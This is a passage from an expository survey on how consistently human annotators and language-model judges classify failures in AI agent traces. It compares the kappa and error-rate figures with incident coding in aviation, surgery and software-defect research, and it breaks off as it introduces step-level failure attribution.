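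The rule is sensible, but it shifts the disagreement to when the plan became hopeless. In the phone login, the documentation had already stated that the username was a phone number. An annotator who noticed that line would count each further attempt with the email address as repetition, while one who missed it would see an agent reasonably trying again after an unhelpful error message.

Annotators also disagree more when they have to infer what the agent understood. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which covers agents that fix visual bugs by operating a program's interface, two reviewers labelled the same 32 runs. They agreed on every run about whether the agent had obtained relevant information from the running program, and on 28 of 32 about whether it had checked the interface again after its final edit. They agreed less about whether the agent had correctly interpreted what it saw or diagnosed the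 fault. Many of these disagreements were over whether to write "not observed" or "unknown", which is hard to decide when the trace records the agent's actions but only some of its reasoning. The researchers treat these labels as exploratory.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a similar result from 50 runs by agents that carry out research projects. Annotators agreed more easily about failures that left something to inspect, such as code that contradicted the final report, than about failures that required them to judge how well the agent had monitored its own thinking. The researchers are less confident in their findings about the second kind.

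Another difficult boundary is between the agent and its surroundings. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* gives the example of a failed tool call. The failure belongs to the agent if it invented a wrong argument, but not if the request was valid and the outside service was down. If the service returned a malformed response and the agent failed to check it, an annotator may label the failure "mixed". The phone login would be a hard case under these rules, because a field in the app had a misleading name and the agent ignored the documentation that explained it. In the full collection, only ten of 1,196 GitHub failures were labeled mixed. Perhaps shared responsibility is that rare, but the rules also limit the label to cases where both sides contributed materially or the evidence does not settle the matter, so annotators may usually have assigned the failure to one side.

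These disagreements all concern failures that both annotators noticed, but annotators may also notice different failures. For *MASIF*, two people independently audited 45 traces that a language model had already labelled. They both accepted 64 of the 73 existing labels they reviewed (88%), but they never rejected the same label, so kappa for these decisions is zero or slightly negative. They also looked for failures the model had missed and found 21 between them, of which only five appeared on both lists.

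Approving someone else's label is much easier than finding a failure unaided, so studies that test only approval can make a taxonomy look more reliable than it is. For a separate part of its study, *Beyond Fault Localization* had two reviewers accept or reject 180 existing failure-mode labels. They made the same decision on 97.2% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.53. Neither number measures how often the reviewers would have chosen the same label without seeing one first.

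### Whether coarser categories do better

Merging failure modes that annotators struggle to tell apart can raise agreement. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, overlap between annotators rose from 0.73 on the narrow labels to 0.82 on the six broad ones. Some of this increase is automatic, because two people who chose different narrow labels within the same broad category count as agreeing on the broad one.

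Overlap also doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two broad categories were very common, with failures to recover from an error appearing in 94.9% of failed runs and faulty group decisions in 83.4%. Two annotators who assigned just those two categories to every run would overlap perfectly even if they hadn't read any of the runs.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, annotators labeled each failure by source (the agent, its surroundings or both), stage of the work, capability involved and type. The agreement scores do correct for chance, and they show a smaller and less consistent advantage for short lists of labels.

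| Label | Options | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

For the failures taken from papers, annotators agreed more when choosing among 65 types than when choosing among five stages, so the clarity of the categories probably matters as much as their number. A type such as "external API or tool failure" is fairly concrete. To choose a stage, the annotator has to decide whether a mistake began when the agent interpreted the goal, made a plan or acted, and the source may not contain enough detail to tell.

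However, kappa can hide a practical advantage of coarse labels. If the 150 GitHub failures had roughly the same mix of labels as the full collection, the two annotators agreed on the source of about 85% of them and on the type of about 69%. The kappas are close because chance agreement is much less likely with 65 types. The difference in raw agreement matters to a developer who wants to know how many failures are mislabeled.

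Merging also works only if annotators were confusing the merged categories with each other. Luan and colleagues combined "step repetition" with "unaware of termination conditions", but the result was the least reliable of their four categories because it was hard to distinguish from unresolved runtime conditions. Merging those two as well would probably have improved agreement, but they use the categories to choose what to tell the agent. For repeated or stalled progress, they ask for an action that moves the task forward, while for an unresolved condition they tell the agent to deal with the problem before continuing. With a merged label, a developer would not know which instruction to give.

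## Labels assigned by language models

Six people built MAST from about 150 traces, each working more than 20 hours, or roughly 48 minutes of work per trace. At that pace, one person would need about 1,300 hours to read the 1,642 traces now in the collection. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label them instead, and most large counts of agent failures also come from a language model because human labeling takes so long. The released data include human labels for only 19 traces.

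The kappa of 0.88 describes agreement among three people, who assigned very few of the labels behind the published frequencies. This is easy to miss in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, which says that MAST's failure modes came from manual annotation with a kappa of 0.88. It then gives the shares for specification issues (42%) and inter-agent misalignment (37%) without mentioning that a model assigned most of the underlying labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a dataset of labels for 1,242 of the traces, names the model, o1, and reports its agreement with the experts.

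### How well o1 matched the experts

Cemri and colleagues compared o1's labels with the experts' on traces from the human agreement study. Kappa was 0.58 when o1 had only the definitions and rose to 0.77 with worked examples in the prompt. With the examples, o1 gave the same yes/no verdict as the experts 94% of the time. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (recall), and the experts had marked 83% of the failures it reported (precision).

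The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because these figures together imply that the experts answered "yes" in only about 15% of their decisions. An annotator who never marked anything would have scored about 85%. *Ask Your Advisor* compares the 94% with the result for its own automatic judge, which chose the same primary mode as a human checker in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%). But picking the same mode out of 14 is much harder than agreeing on questions whose answer is usually "no", so the judge with the lower score may be the better one. With only 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 87.5% is about 74% to 95%.

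The test of o1 was even smaller, since the agreement study covered at most 21 traces. Only the last few have human labels for the final 14 modes, so to use the others, Cemri and colleagues would have had to convert the old labels.

Still, o1's kappa of 0.77 compares well with the larger studies of human annotators, where kappa was mostly between 0.57 and 0.76. If that figure holds up on more traces, o1 agrees with an expert about as well as another trained person would.

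### What the errors do to the counts

Even a good annotator can produce badly wrong counts for rare modes. The reason is specificity, the share of traces without a failure that the annotator correctly leaves unmarked. Cemri and colleagues' figures imply a value for o1. Suppose o1 made 1,000 decisions and the experts marked a failure in N of them:

1. With recall of 0.77, o1 found 0.77N of the failures and missed 0.23N.
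2. With precision of 0.83, the other 17% of its marks were false, which is 0.77N × 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.16N.
3. Misses and false marks together come to about 0.39N. Accuracy of 94% means 60 errors, so N is about 155.
4. That gives about 24 false marks among the 845 decisions where the experts saw no failure, a rate of 2.9%. Specificity is therefore about 0.97.

(The same numbers give a kappa of 0.76, close to the published 0.77, so the published figures are consistent with each other.)

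The next table shows what would happen in 10,000 traces if o1 had this recall and specificity for every mode and the experts' labels were correct.

| Mode is present in | Real cases | Real cases found | False marks | Total marked | Share of marks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of traces | 200 | 154 | 283 | 437 | 65% |
| 5% | 500 | 385 | 274 | 659 | 42% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,540 | 231 | 1,771 | 13% |
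| 40% | 4,000 | 3,080 | 173 | 3,253 | 5% |

About two thirds of the labels for the rarest mode are false, compared with about one in eight for the mode present in 20% of traces. False labels come from traces without the failure, and nearly all traces lack a rare failure. A developer who opened ten traces labeled with the rarest mode would find the failure in only three or four.

The totals are wrong too. The labels include the rarest mode more than twice as often as it occurs, and they miss some cases of the mode present in 20% of traces. That mode is ten times as common as the rarest one, but the labels make it look only four times as common.

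The 2.9% rate is uncertain. If the test used all 21 traces, o1 made 294 decisions, and only about seven were false marks. Even if those decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be roughly 1.4% to 5.7%. For a mode present in 2% of traces, anywhere from just under half to nearly four fifths of the labels could then be false.

### Correcting a count

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

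true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the rarest mode in the table, the marked share is 0.0437. The numerator is 0.0437 + 0.971 − 1 = 0.0147 and the denominator is 0.77 + 0.971 − 1 = 0.741, which gives 2%, as expected.

The correction estimates how many traces have the failure, but it can't identify which ones. Its accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the error rates used. Suppose a model marks a failure mode in 5% of traces. With a false-mark rate of 2.9%, the corrected share is 2.8%. If the false-mark rate is really 1.4%, the corrected share is 4.8%. If it is 5.7%, the corrected share is below zero, which means the data provide no evidence that the mode occurs.

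The published frequencies suggest that o1's error rates varied from mode to mode. The percentages in MAST's April 2025 table exactly fit a total of 601 labels, with one for "ignored other agent's input" and three for "disobey role specification". The collection then had just over 200 traces, so a false-mark rate of 2.9% should have produced about six false labels for each of these modes, even if neither ever occurred. o1's false-mark rate for these two modes was evidently lower. If 2.9% is right as an average, the rate must have been higher for some other modes.

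A developer who wants to fix the most common failure first needs the failure modes ranked correctly. If the model's error rates are the same for every mode, the counts will be distorted but their order will not change. If the rates differ, the order can change too. Suppose task derailment occurs in 10% of runs and premature termination in 15%, and the model detects 77% of the cases of each. If it also falsely marks derailment in 8% of the runs without it, and premature termination in only 1% of the runs without it, it will report derailment in 14.9% of runs and premature termination in 12.4%. The developer would then fix derailment first, although premature termination is more common.

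False marks also make fixes look less effective than they are. If a fix cuts a failure mode from 4% of runs to 2%, an annotator with o1's average error rates will report a drop from 5.9% to 4.4%, or about a quarter instead of half.

### Panels of models

Estimating error rates takes expert labels, which are expensive, so some researchers instead have several models assign labels and measure how much they agree. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* uses agreement among four models to decide whether a newly generated taxonomy is ready.

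The models label five traces they have not seen before. They first look for errors independently, then compare their lists and keep the errors that at least two of them found. Next they sort each error into one of three broad areas (the system as a whole, a particular agent's role, or knowledge of the subject) and assign it a specific failure mode, with up to two rounds of discussion. The taxonomy passes if it meets a minimum for coverage and kappa for the broad areas averages at least 0.75 across pairs of models. Otherwise the procedure edits the taxonomy and repeats the test on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

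A pass is weak evidence even of consistency. The models settle which errors exist before they classify them, so the score probably leaves out much of the disagreement over whether anything went wrong. They also carry decision rules and examples from one round to the next, much as the MAST annotators carried over lessons from their discussions. Stopping at the first pass also makes a pass more likely. A taxonomy with a 30% chance of passing any one round has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five, even if the edits between rounds don't improve it.

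The researchers say they don't rely on this test for correctness. They checked one taxonomy against TRAIL, a set of 117 traces labelled by four software-engineering experts. Their panel was Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Its kappa with the experts on broad failure areas was 0.725 when the models had to cite passages and could discuss their answers. Under a simpler protocol, kappa was 0.682 with the generated taxonomy and 0.516 with TRAIL's own categories. This is good evidence that models can recognise the general area of a failure, but a developer usually needs the specific mode, which is harder to identify.

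Two other results from the same paper suggest that models report too many failures when they work from a list. On 17 programming tasks that an agent solved in some runs but not others, the median failed run received four failure labels and the median successful run received three. In a separate experiment, a model predicted whether runs had succeeded. Its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when it first had to check each run against every failure mode, because it predicted failure for runs that had succeeded.

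Whether models agree depends on the models and the task. Liu and colleagues used three small models from 2024 to label medical answers, and the models' average kappa was only 0.118. On one set of answers, labels from two of the models led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about whether the medical chatbot recommended a visit to a doctor more or less often when the patient's message lacked detail. Ma and colleagues gave three judge models the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions, and the judges still disagreed about the finer classification of failures.

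Low agreement like this is at least a warning, but high agreement can be harder to interpret because models may miss the same problems. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, raises this concern about a system in which Claude agents audited instructions written for other Claude agents. The paper reports a kappa of 0.80 for its defect categories, based on 18 defects, but cautions that this does not validate agreement among people. In a more direct test, Calboreanu planted five inconsistencies in a small set of instructions and had models from four companies look for them. Together, the models found all five. Because the faults were known in advance, the models' findings could be checked without relying on agreement. But an inconsistency such as a mismatched field name is easier to define than an agent's failure to ask for clarification.

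### When models agree with each other more than with people

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement among models predicts agreement with people. They studied students' mistakes in online mathematics tutoring, but the task resembles labelling an agent trace. An annotator reads a dialogue that ends in a wrong answer and decides why the student went wrong. Five labels describe possible reasons: being unsure, answering a different question, choosing the wrong operation, misunderstanding the concept, or making a slip while using the right method. A sixth, "not applicable", is for dialogues that don't contain enough information.

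Two researchers who knew the codebook well independently labelled 100 dialogue segments. They disagreed on 29 (kappa = 0.588) and then resolved these without seeing any model's answers. Three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, received the same codebook and 17 worked examples. Each model labelled every segment three times, and its most frequent answer became its final label.

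| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model with the settled human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the three models with the human labels | 0.568 |
| Each model with another model | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models must often have made the same mistakes, so the last row alone makes the labels look more reliable than they are. The kappas imply that each model matched the human labels on roughly 70% of segments. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, any two of them would give the same answer on at most 58% of segments (49% where both were right and 9% where both were wrong). They actually gave the same answer on about 85%.

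Whatever the correct label, the models' most common shared mistake was to diagnose a conceptual misunderstanding. They also seldom marked a segment as impossible to diagnose. Humans labeled 21 segments "not applicable", while each model used that label for only 9 or 10. In one of those 21 segments, the student had correctly stated two steps of a division when the transcript became unclear, yet all three models diagnosed a conceptual misunderstanding.

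Voting among the models didn't help, because a vote removes only the mistakes that most of them don't make. Using a stronger model didn't help either. Gemini 3.6 Flash with maximum reasoning had a kappa of 0.594 with the human labels, practically the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The models' kappas were similar to the 0.588 between the two people, but they aren't directly comparable because the models' scores measure agreement with the settled labels, while the 0.588 measures the people's agreement with each other. If each dispute was settled in favor of one of the two people, they matched the settled labels on about 85% of segments on average, for a kappa of roughly 0.8. That figure favors the people, because their own labels helped determine the settled ones. A third person who took no part in the discussion would be a better benchmark.

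The study is also small, and Cohn and colleagues chose many segments because they were hard to classify. Agreement on ordinary cases might be higher. The result shows that models from three leading companies can agree closely and all be wrong, though it does not show that models make the same kinds of mistakes on agent traces. A developer who has a panel of models but no human labels can't rule out such shared errors.

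The problem can spread if researchers train new tools on labels from models. For *RECAST*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used generative AI to help build a training set of 1,496 failed runs, each with one step marked as the root cause. Their tool picked the labelled step in 45% of runs in one part of a standard benchmark and 33% in another. If models that share a bias choose the labels in such a set, individually or by vote, a tool trained on those labels will learn the bias as if it were correct.

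### The case for using models anyway

Without a model, most developers would have no labels, because they won't spend 1,300 hours reading traces from a system that will have changed by the time they finish. A model can label every trace, including those from successful runs, which a team short of time would probably skip.

A model also applies the same written definitions to every trace, whereas people get tired and change their standards as they go. Its answers still vary somewhat between runs, so Cohn and colleagues ran each model three times.

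The biggest advantage may be that a model can relabel every trace when the definitions change. After the MAST team revised its list of modes, someone would have had to reread the old traces to make the human labels comparable. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* depends on relabelling traces with little effort. In one experiment, an automated search repeatedly redesigned a system that solves olympiad problems, and the taxonomy changed with it, from 36 failure modes at the start to 16 at the end. By the 92nd redesign, 12 of the 28 modes in use midway through the search no longer appeared.

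Changing the model, prompt or definitions can alter the error rates. The kappa of 0.77 was measured using o1 with a particular set of definitions and examples. Newer models may well do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test of all 14 modes with a 2026 model and a larger set of human labels.

Before acting on one label, a developer can check it without repeating the whole test by having someone review a random sample of the traces that the model filed under that mode. The share of traces where the failure is really there estimates the model's precision for that mode on that system, without assuming that all modes have the same error rate. If the share is low, most of the model's count is false marks. The check doesn't measure how many cases the model missed. At the MAST team's pace, 30 traces would take about 24 hours.

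## How reliably other industries classify incidents

Airlines, hospitals and software companies were sorting their failures into categories long before anyone did so for AI agents. As with agents, the aim is largely to find the common problems and work on those first. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well the annotators, usually called coders in this literature, agree with each other. Coders who know the case well and are used to the categories tend to reach a kappa of about 0.65 to 0.8, while those working from short reports about systems they have never used often score about half that.

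### HFACS and its four levels

One of the best-known schemes for classifying accidents is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US military aviation. Its 19 categories fall into four levels, from the person whose action led directly to the accident to the organisation.

| Level | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
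| Unsafe acts | What the pilot or other operator did wrong | Decision error; skill-based error; perceptual error; routine violation; exceptional violation |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Circumstances that made the act more likely | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental state; adverse physiological state; physical or mental limitation; poor crew coordination; poor personal readiness |
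| Unsafe supervision | What the operator's supervisors did or failed to do | Inadequate supervision; inappropriate planned operation; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violation |
| Organisational influences | Decisions and habits higher up | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

A coder could describe the failed phone login at all four levels of HFACS. The phone agent's use of an email address is an unsafe act, probably a decision error. The app's misleading field name is part of the technological environment. The supervisor agent gave a wrong instruction and didn't follow it up, which is inadequate supervision. The developers may never have required agents to report input formats, which falls under organisational process. Coders can record all of these causes instead of choosing one, but they have to agree on each.

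Studies of HFACS usually test only how consistently two or more coders, working independently, sort a list of causal factors from a finished investigation. Their agreement doesn't show whether two investigators would have drawn up the same list, which may be the harder task. In the *MASIF* audit, two people looking for missed failures mostly found different ones.

### The developers' tests and an outside one

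In *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed HFACS research from 2001 to 2014. They found 14 peer-reviewed papers with reliability data, and most reported acceptable agreement, both between coders and between one coder's answers on different occasions. Agreement was higher when coders had more training, when samples were larger, and when researchers had made fewer changes to the framework. A larger sample makes a kappa more precise but gives no obvious reason for it to be higher, so perhaps the larger studies were also better organised.

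Two of the three reviewers invented HFACS, so they have a stake in the result. Their finding about changes to the framework may also have another explanation. The US Department of Defense has its own version, which O'Connor describes in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense HFACS* as adding a finer level of categories to the original. If coders agree less when they use a version like that, the cause may be the extra detail rather than the departure from the original.

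Wiegmann and Shappell also took part in a large test with practitioners. For *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops and had them classify 95 real causal factors, five for each category. In a dissertation with the same title, Ergai (2013) concluded that HFACS was reasonably reliable overall but that five categories, about a quarter of the scheme, fell below the minimum threshold. The overall result therefore gives a safety manager little reason to rely on those five categories when choosing fixes.

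The design of the test with 95 factors probably favoured high agreement. Rare categories appeared as often as common ones, which makes a good kappa much easier to get. Somebody must also have decided beforehand which category each factor belonged to, and factors that clearly fit one category are easier to classify than those that come up in new accidents.

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) reports a worse result in military air traffic control. A group of air traffic controllers and a group of human factors specialists both showed low consensus on the categories. So neither operational nor theoretical expertise was enough on its own, at least in that small organisation.

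A second paper with the same title as Olsen's carries a retraction notice. The retraction may only mean that the same trial was published twice, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on Olsen's result. The retracted paper describes coders who trained from a self-paced workbook and then coded the findings of 14 incident reports. If Olsen's coders did the same, they had much less preparation than people who attended a two-day workshop. The contrast with the developers' scores therefore doesn't prove that outsiders can't use HFACS, because the training and the material also differed.

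Results from hospitals fall in the middle of the range. For *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts use HFACS to classify problems that observers had recorded in cardiovascular operating rooms, at a teaching hospital system and a non-teaching one. Kappa was 0.635 in one study and 0.642 in the other. For preconditions for unsafe acts alone, it was 0.660 and 0.726. HFACS's developers again co-wrote the paper, so these figures are unlikely to understate its reliability. They are also very close to the scores in the larger studies of agent failures, so annotators classify agent failures about as consistently as trained analysts classify operating-room problems.

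### Two studies of software defects

Software engineers often classify a defect after they have fixed it. In Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which IBM introduced in 1992, the "defect type" describes the correction, such as changing how the code assigns a value, adding a missing check or rewriting an algorithm. *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification* (Freimut, Denger and Ketterer, 2005) explains that programmers can choose a category almost objectively because they know what they changed.

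El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, tested a version of ODC with 11 categories on a data-analysis program at a German company. Two inspectors, one of whom had written the code, each recorded and categorized the defects they found before meeting to compare results. The first pair of inspectors had a kappa of 0.66 on 99 defects, and the second pair, which shared a member with the first, had a kappa of 0.82 on 41 defects.

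The gap between the pairs may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals, estimated from the published mix of categories, overlap (roughly 0.54 to 0.78 and 0.65 to 0.99). Also, two thirds of the defects in the smaller set were documentation problems, such as a missing comment, and these may be easier to recognise than faults in the logic.

In 2004, Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin reported a much less encouraging result with another variant of ODC. Falessi and Cantone's *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* describes the coders as eight people with at least a master's degree but limited experience classifying defects. Each independently classified 30 faults from a repository. Henningsson and Wohlin concluded that the material they had provided was not good enough to produce agreement.

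The most likely reason for the different results is that the German inspectors knew far more about the defects. They worked on the program and had just found the defects themselves. The project had also adapted the categories to its code. It dropped the one for timing problems, which couldn't occur in that kind of program, and added others, such as naming conventions. Henningsson and Wohlin's coders had to classify faults that other people had found, using categories they had little practice with.

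The choice of defects made agreement easier for the German inspectors too. El Emam and Wieczorek could compare labels only for defects that both inspectors in a pair had found, and those are probably clearer than defects that only one of them noticed. They tried to allow for this by simulating labels for the defects each inspector had missed, using the pattern of confusions in the defects that inspector had found. In the simulation, kappa averaged 0.80 for the first pair and 0.76 for the second, and almost never fell below 0.6. But the simulation could not show whether the missed defects were harder to classify, because it assumed they were not.

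Only 99 of the 432 defects in the first set (23%) and 41 of the 173 in the second (24%) appeared on both inspectors' lists. The kappas do not show this low overlap, which arose partly because the inspectors specialised in different types of defect.

### What the coders had to work with

Other studies fit the idea that knowledge of the case matters. Freimut and colleagues worked with Bosch to build a defect classification scheme for its engine-control software, basing the categories on interviews with the developers who would use them. The developers labelled 68 specification defects after fixing them, and the person responsible for the categories then labelled the same defects. The two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.65. These are about the best conditions a company could arrange, so 0.65 may be close to the best an ordinary team can expect.

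Outsiders with only a written report have done worse. Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues (2012), in *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, gave 78 bug reports from a web application to three master's students and three experienced engineers. The coders had to decide which of six aspects of quality, such as reliability or usability, each defect affected. They could choose several, and the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping answers. Kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.21 to 0.61, though each figure rests on only about 13 reports. All six coders said they would pay a little for more detail in the bug reports. The company's developers had fixed every one of these defects, so a report can be good enough for developers to fix a defect but not for an outsider to classify it.

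Shape of Code, a blog about software-engineering data, calculated how well five people agreed when they classified defect reports by impact on the user. They had read 962 reports from one project and 675 from another, choosing among up to 13 kinds of impact. Kappa was about 0.26 to 0.33. The blog's author suggests that agreement was low because the five didn't know enough about the projects.

| Study | Coders | Material | Cases | Categories | Kappa |
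|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Emam and Wieczorek, first pair | Two inspectors on the project | The code itself | 99 | 11 | 0.66 |
| El Emam and Wieczorek, second pair | Two inspectors on the project | The code itself | 41 | 11 | 0.82 |
| Freimut and colleagues | Developers who fixed the defects; person responsible for the scheme | Defects in their own product | 68 | About 10 | 0.65 |
| Cohen and colleagues, surgery | Three trained analysts | Observers' records | Two hospital systems | HFACS | 0.635 and 0.642 |
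| Vetro' and colleagues | Three students, three engineers | Bug reports | 78 | 6 | 0.21 to 0.61 |
| Vetro' and colleagues | The same six people | Bug reports | 78 | 22 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Shape of Code | Five people | Defect reports | 962 and 675 | Up to 13 | About 0.26 to 0.33 |

The pattern is suggestive, but the coders with the best material also had the most experience with the product, and the coders were not all answering the same questions. Identifying what someone changed in a line of code is probably easier than identifying which quality of the software suffered.

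People can disagree about how to classify a defect even when they see the code itself. Falessi and Cantone gave 112 second-year students 24 short pieces of code, each with one defect and comments showing the correction. On average, 69% of the students chose the most popular category for a defect, and for some defects fewer than half did.

### Training and finer categories

Falessi and Cantone's experiment is mainly about training. All the students attended six hours of lectures on ODC, but the lecturers deliberately gave more worked examples of some kinds of defect than of others. Two randomly chosen students would pick the same category about 40% of the time for defects with no similar example in the lectures, and 83% of the time for defects with two or more. With six equally common categories, those figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.28 and 0.80.

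That is almost as large an increase as the one between the first and second MAST rounds, and here the definitions stayed the same. But Falessi and Cantone's students improved on defects that resembled the examples. Their low agreement on the others suggests they had learned to recognise particular cases but could not apply the definitions to new ones. The researchers extrapolate that expert professionals should approach perfect agreement, but the result at Bosch does little to support this.

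The students seldom showed doubt. They could leave an answer blank or give two categories, but they did so only about 3% of the time, while about 28% of their answers were a single category other than the most popular one. Analysts therefore can't rely on coders to flag the hard cases.

Adding written rules may not improve agreement between coders. Vetro' and colleagues drew up extra guidelines after a trial run by one of the researchers, and introduced them halfway through the experiment. Average kappa for the six aspects of quality then fell from 0.43 to 0.34. The second half used different bug reports, which may have been harder, but all six coders said the guidelines were not very useful overall. Someone who has just resolved difficult cases may write rules that make sense mainly to people who remember those cases.

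Finer categories lowered agreement among the students but not among the engineers. The international standard that Vetro' and colleagues used divides the six aspects of quality into 22 narrower ones, and the coders chose among those as well. The students' average kappa fell from about 0.38 to 0.23, while the engineers' stayed at about 0.38. The engineers were also co-authors of the paper, though they took no part in designing the experiment, so their advantage might come from experience or from a shared outlook. The number of categories alone doesn't determine how well people agree, which *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* also found with its 65 types of agent failure.

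When raters confuse two categories, their disagreements usually show which ones. El Emam and Wieczorek found that inspectors often confused "data" with "assignment", and developers confirmed this. Merging the two categories raised kappa from 0.66 to 0.73 for the first pair of inspectors and made no difference for the second. They suggested either merging the categories permanently or defining the difference better. A developer should choose based on whether the two categories call for different changes.

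### Which statistic to trust

In *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, Ross, Wallace and Davies argue that a coding scheme is useful only to the extent that its users can agree on which codes apply to an event. They identify three problems in how safety researchers measure that agreement: the use of correlations, the calculation and reporting of indices of concordance, and corrections for chance.

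Two coders' category totals can correlate perfectly even if the coders disagree about every incident. For example, each could sort the same 40 incidents into 16 decision errors, 12 skill-based errors, 8 routine violations and 4 perceptual errors, without putting any incident in the same category as the other coder did. El Emam and Wieczorek make the same distinction between association and agreement. A developer who compares two annotators' bar charts of failure modes is checking association. Matching charts might be enough to decide which mode is the most common, but they don't show that the annotators found it in the same traces.

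An index of concordance is the number of agreements divided by the total number of agreements and disagreements. As with MAST's multiple labels, the result depends on what counts as an agreement. In HFACS it also depends on the level of comparison, because two coders who choose "decision error" and "skill-based error" disagree about the category but agree that there was an unsafe act.

Correcting for chance agreement makes little difference when there are many equally common categories. With 19 such categories, raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.68. The choice of correction matters much more when one category dominates, as it did for the rare failure modes.

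In a later book, Wallace and Ross call the common reliability coefficients problematic and prefer to report simple conditional probabilities, namely sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity. El Emam and Wieczorek had earlier preferred kappa because it subtracts the agreement that inspectors' habits would produce by themselves. For example, two inspectors who both tend to put defects under "documentation" will often agree, whatever the defects are.

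Sensitivity and specificity strictly require a set of correct answers, which accident investigators seldom have. Some researchers create one. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested a scheme for classifying accidents in outdoor activities, with 14 broad codes and 107 specific factors, for both agreement and accuracy against a reference standard. Without a reference standard, one coder's answers can serve as the reference for the other's. For a rare failure mode such as information withholding, the result is close to kappa, but "the second annotator confirmed two out of five" is much easier to understand.

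### Where agent traces differ

An agent trace is closer to the raw event than an accident report is. A report's writer decides what to leave out, so if the report mentions no warning from a supervisor, a coder can't tell whether the supervisor gave none or the writer thought it unimportant. Ross and Plunkett (2004), in *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management*, argue that written accounts are acceptable evidence if people analyse them systematically, and that they contain a lot of information about what staff meant to do. Their argument is reasonable, but systematic analysis can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down. In the trace of the phone login, an annotator can read the line of documentation the phone agent retrieved and the exact words it then sent to the supervisor.

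Traces may also not record the contents of an outside database or all of the agent's reasoning, which is why the reviewers for *CUA-SWE* had trouble choosing between "not observed" and "unknown". Traces are also long because they record so much. If two inspectors of a fairly small program had only about a quarter of their defects in common, two annotators reading 15,000 lines may well notice different failures. A developer could have a language model summarise each trace first, but the annotators would then be working from a report again, and what it left out would depend on the model.

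Being able to replay a run is a bigger advantage. Investigators can't repeat an accident with one instruction changed, so when they disagree about a cause, they have to argue from the available evidence or, at best, a simulator. A developer who isn't sure whether to blame the supervisor agent or the phone agent can change the supervisor's message in one rerun and the phone agent's instructions in another. In the Wordle example, this kind of test undermined a diagnosis that had looked sensible. But agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

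Reruns would also let agent developers label failures at the same stage as software engineers do. Henningsson's thesis, *A Fault Classification Approach to Software Process Improvement*, proposes classifying a fault when somebody corrects it. An agent developer could give a failed run a provisional label, try some changes, and record a final label once one works. The final label comes too late to guide that repair, but a collection of final labels can guide later work. Bosch found from its label counts that specification reviews often missed three types of correction, and it changed its review process as a result. Agreement on individual labels was far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.65, but the overall distribution was fairly steady. When Freimut and colleagues split the reviews into two halves, the shares of nine categories differed by three percentage points or less, and the tenth by eight.

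## What it means for one step to cause a failure

Developers also need to know where in a failed run to intervene, which is the purpose of failure attribution. To name the responsible agent and step consistently, annotators need a rule for what makes a step responsible. Researchers have published several such rules, which give different answers for the same run.

### The usual definition

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in these runs. The definition behind the labels starts with a failed run, τ, in which agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps unchanged, and call the resulting run τ′. Write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that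 succeeds. Then:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

A mistake is decisive if Δ(i, t) = 1, meaning that correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes in a run pass this test, Zhang and colleagues select the earliest:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1

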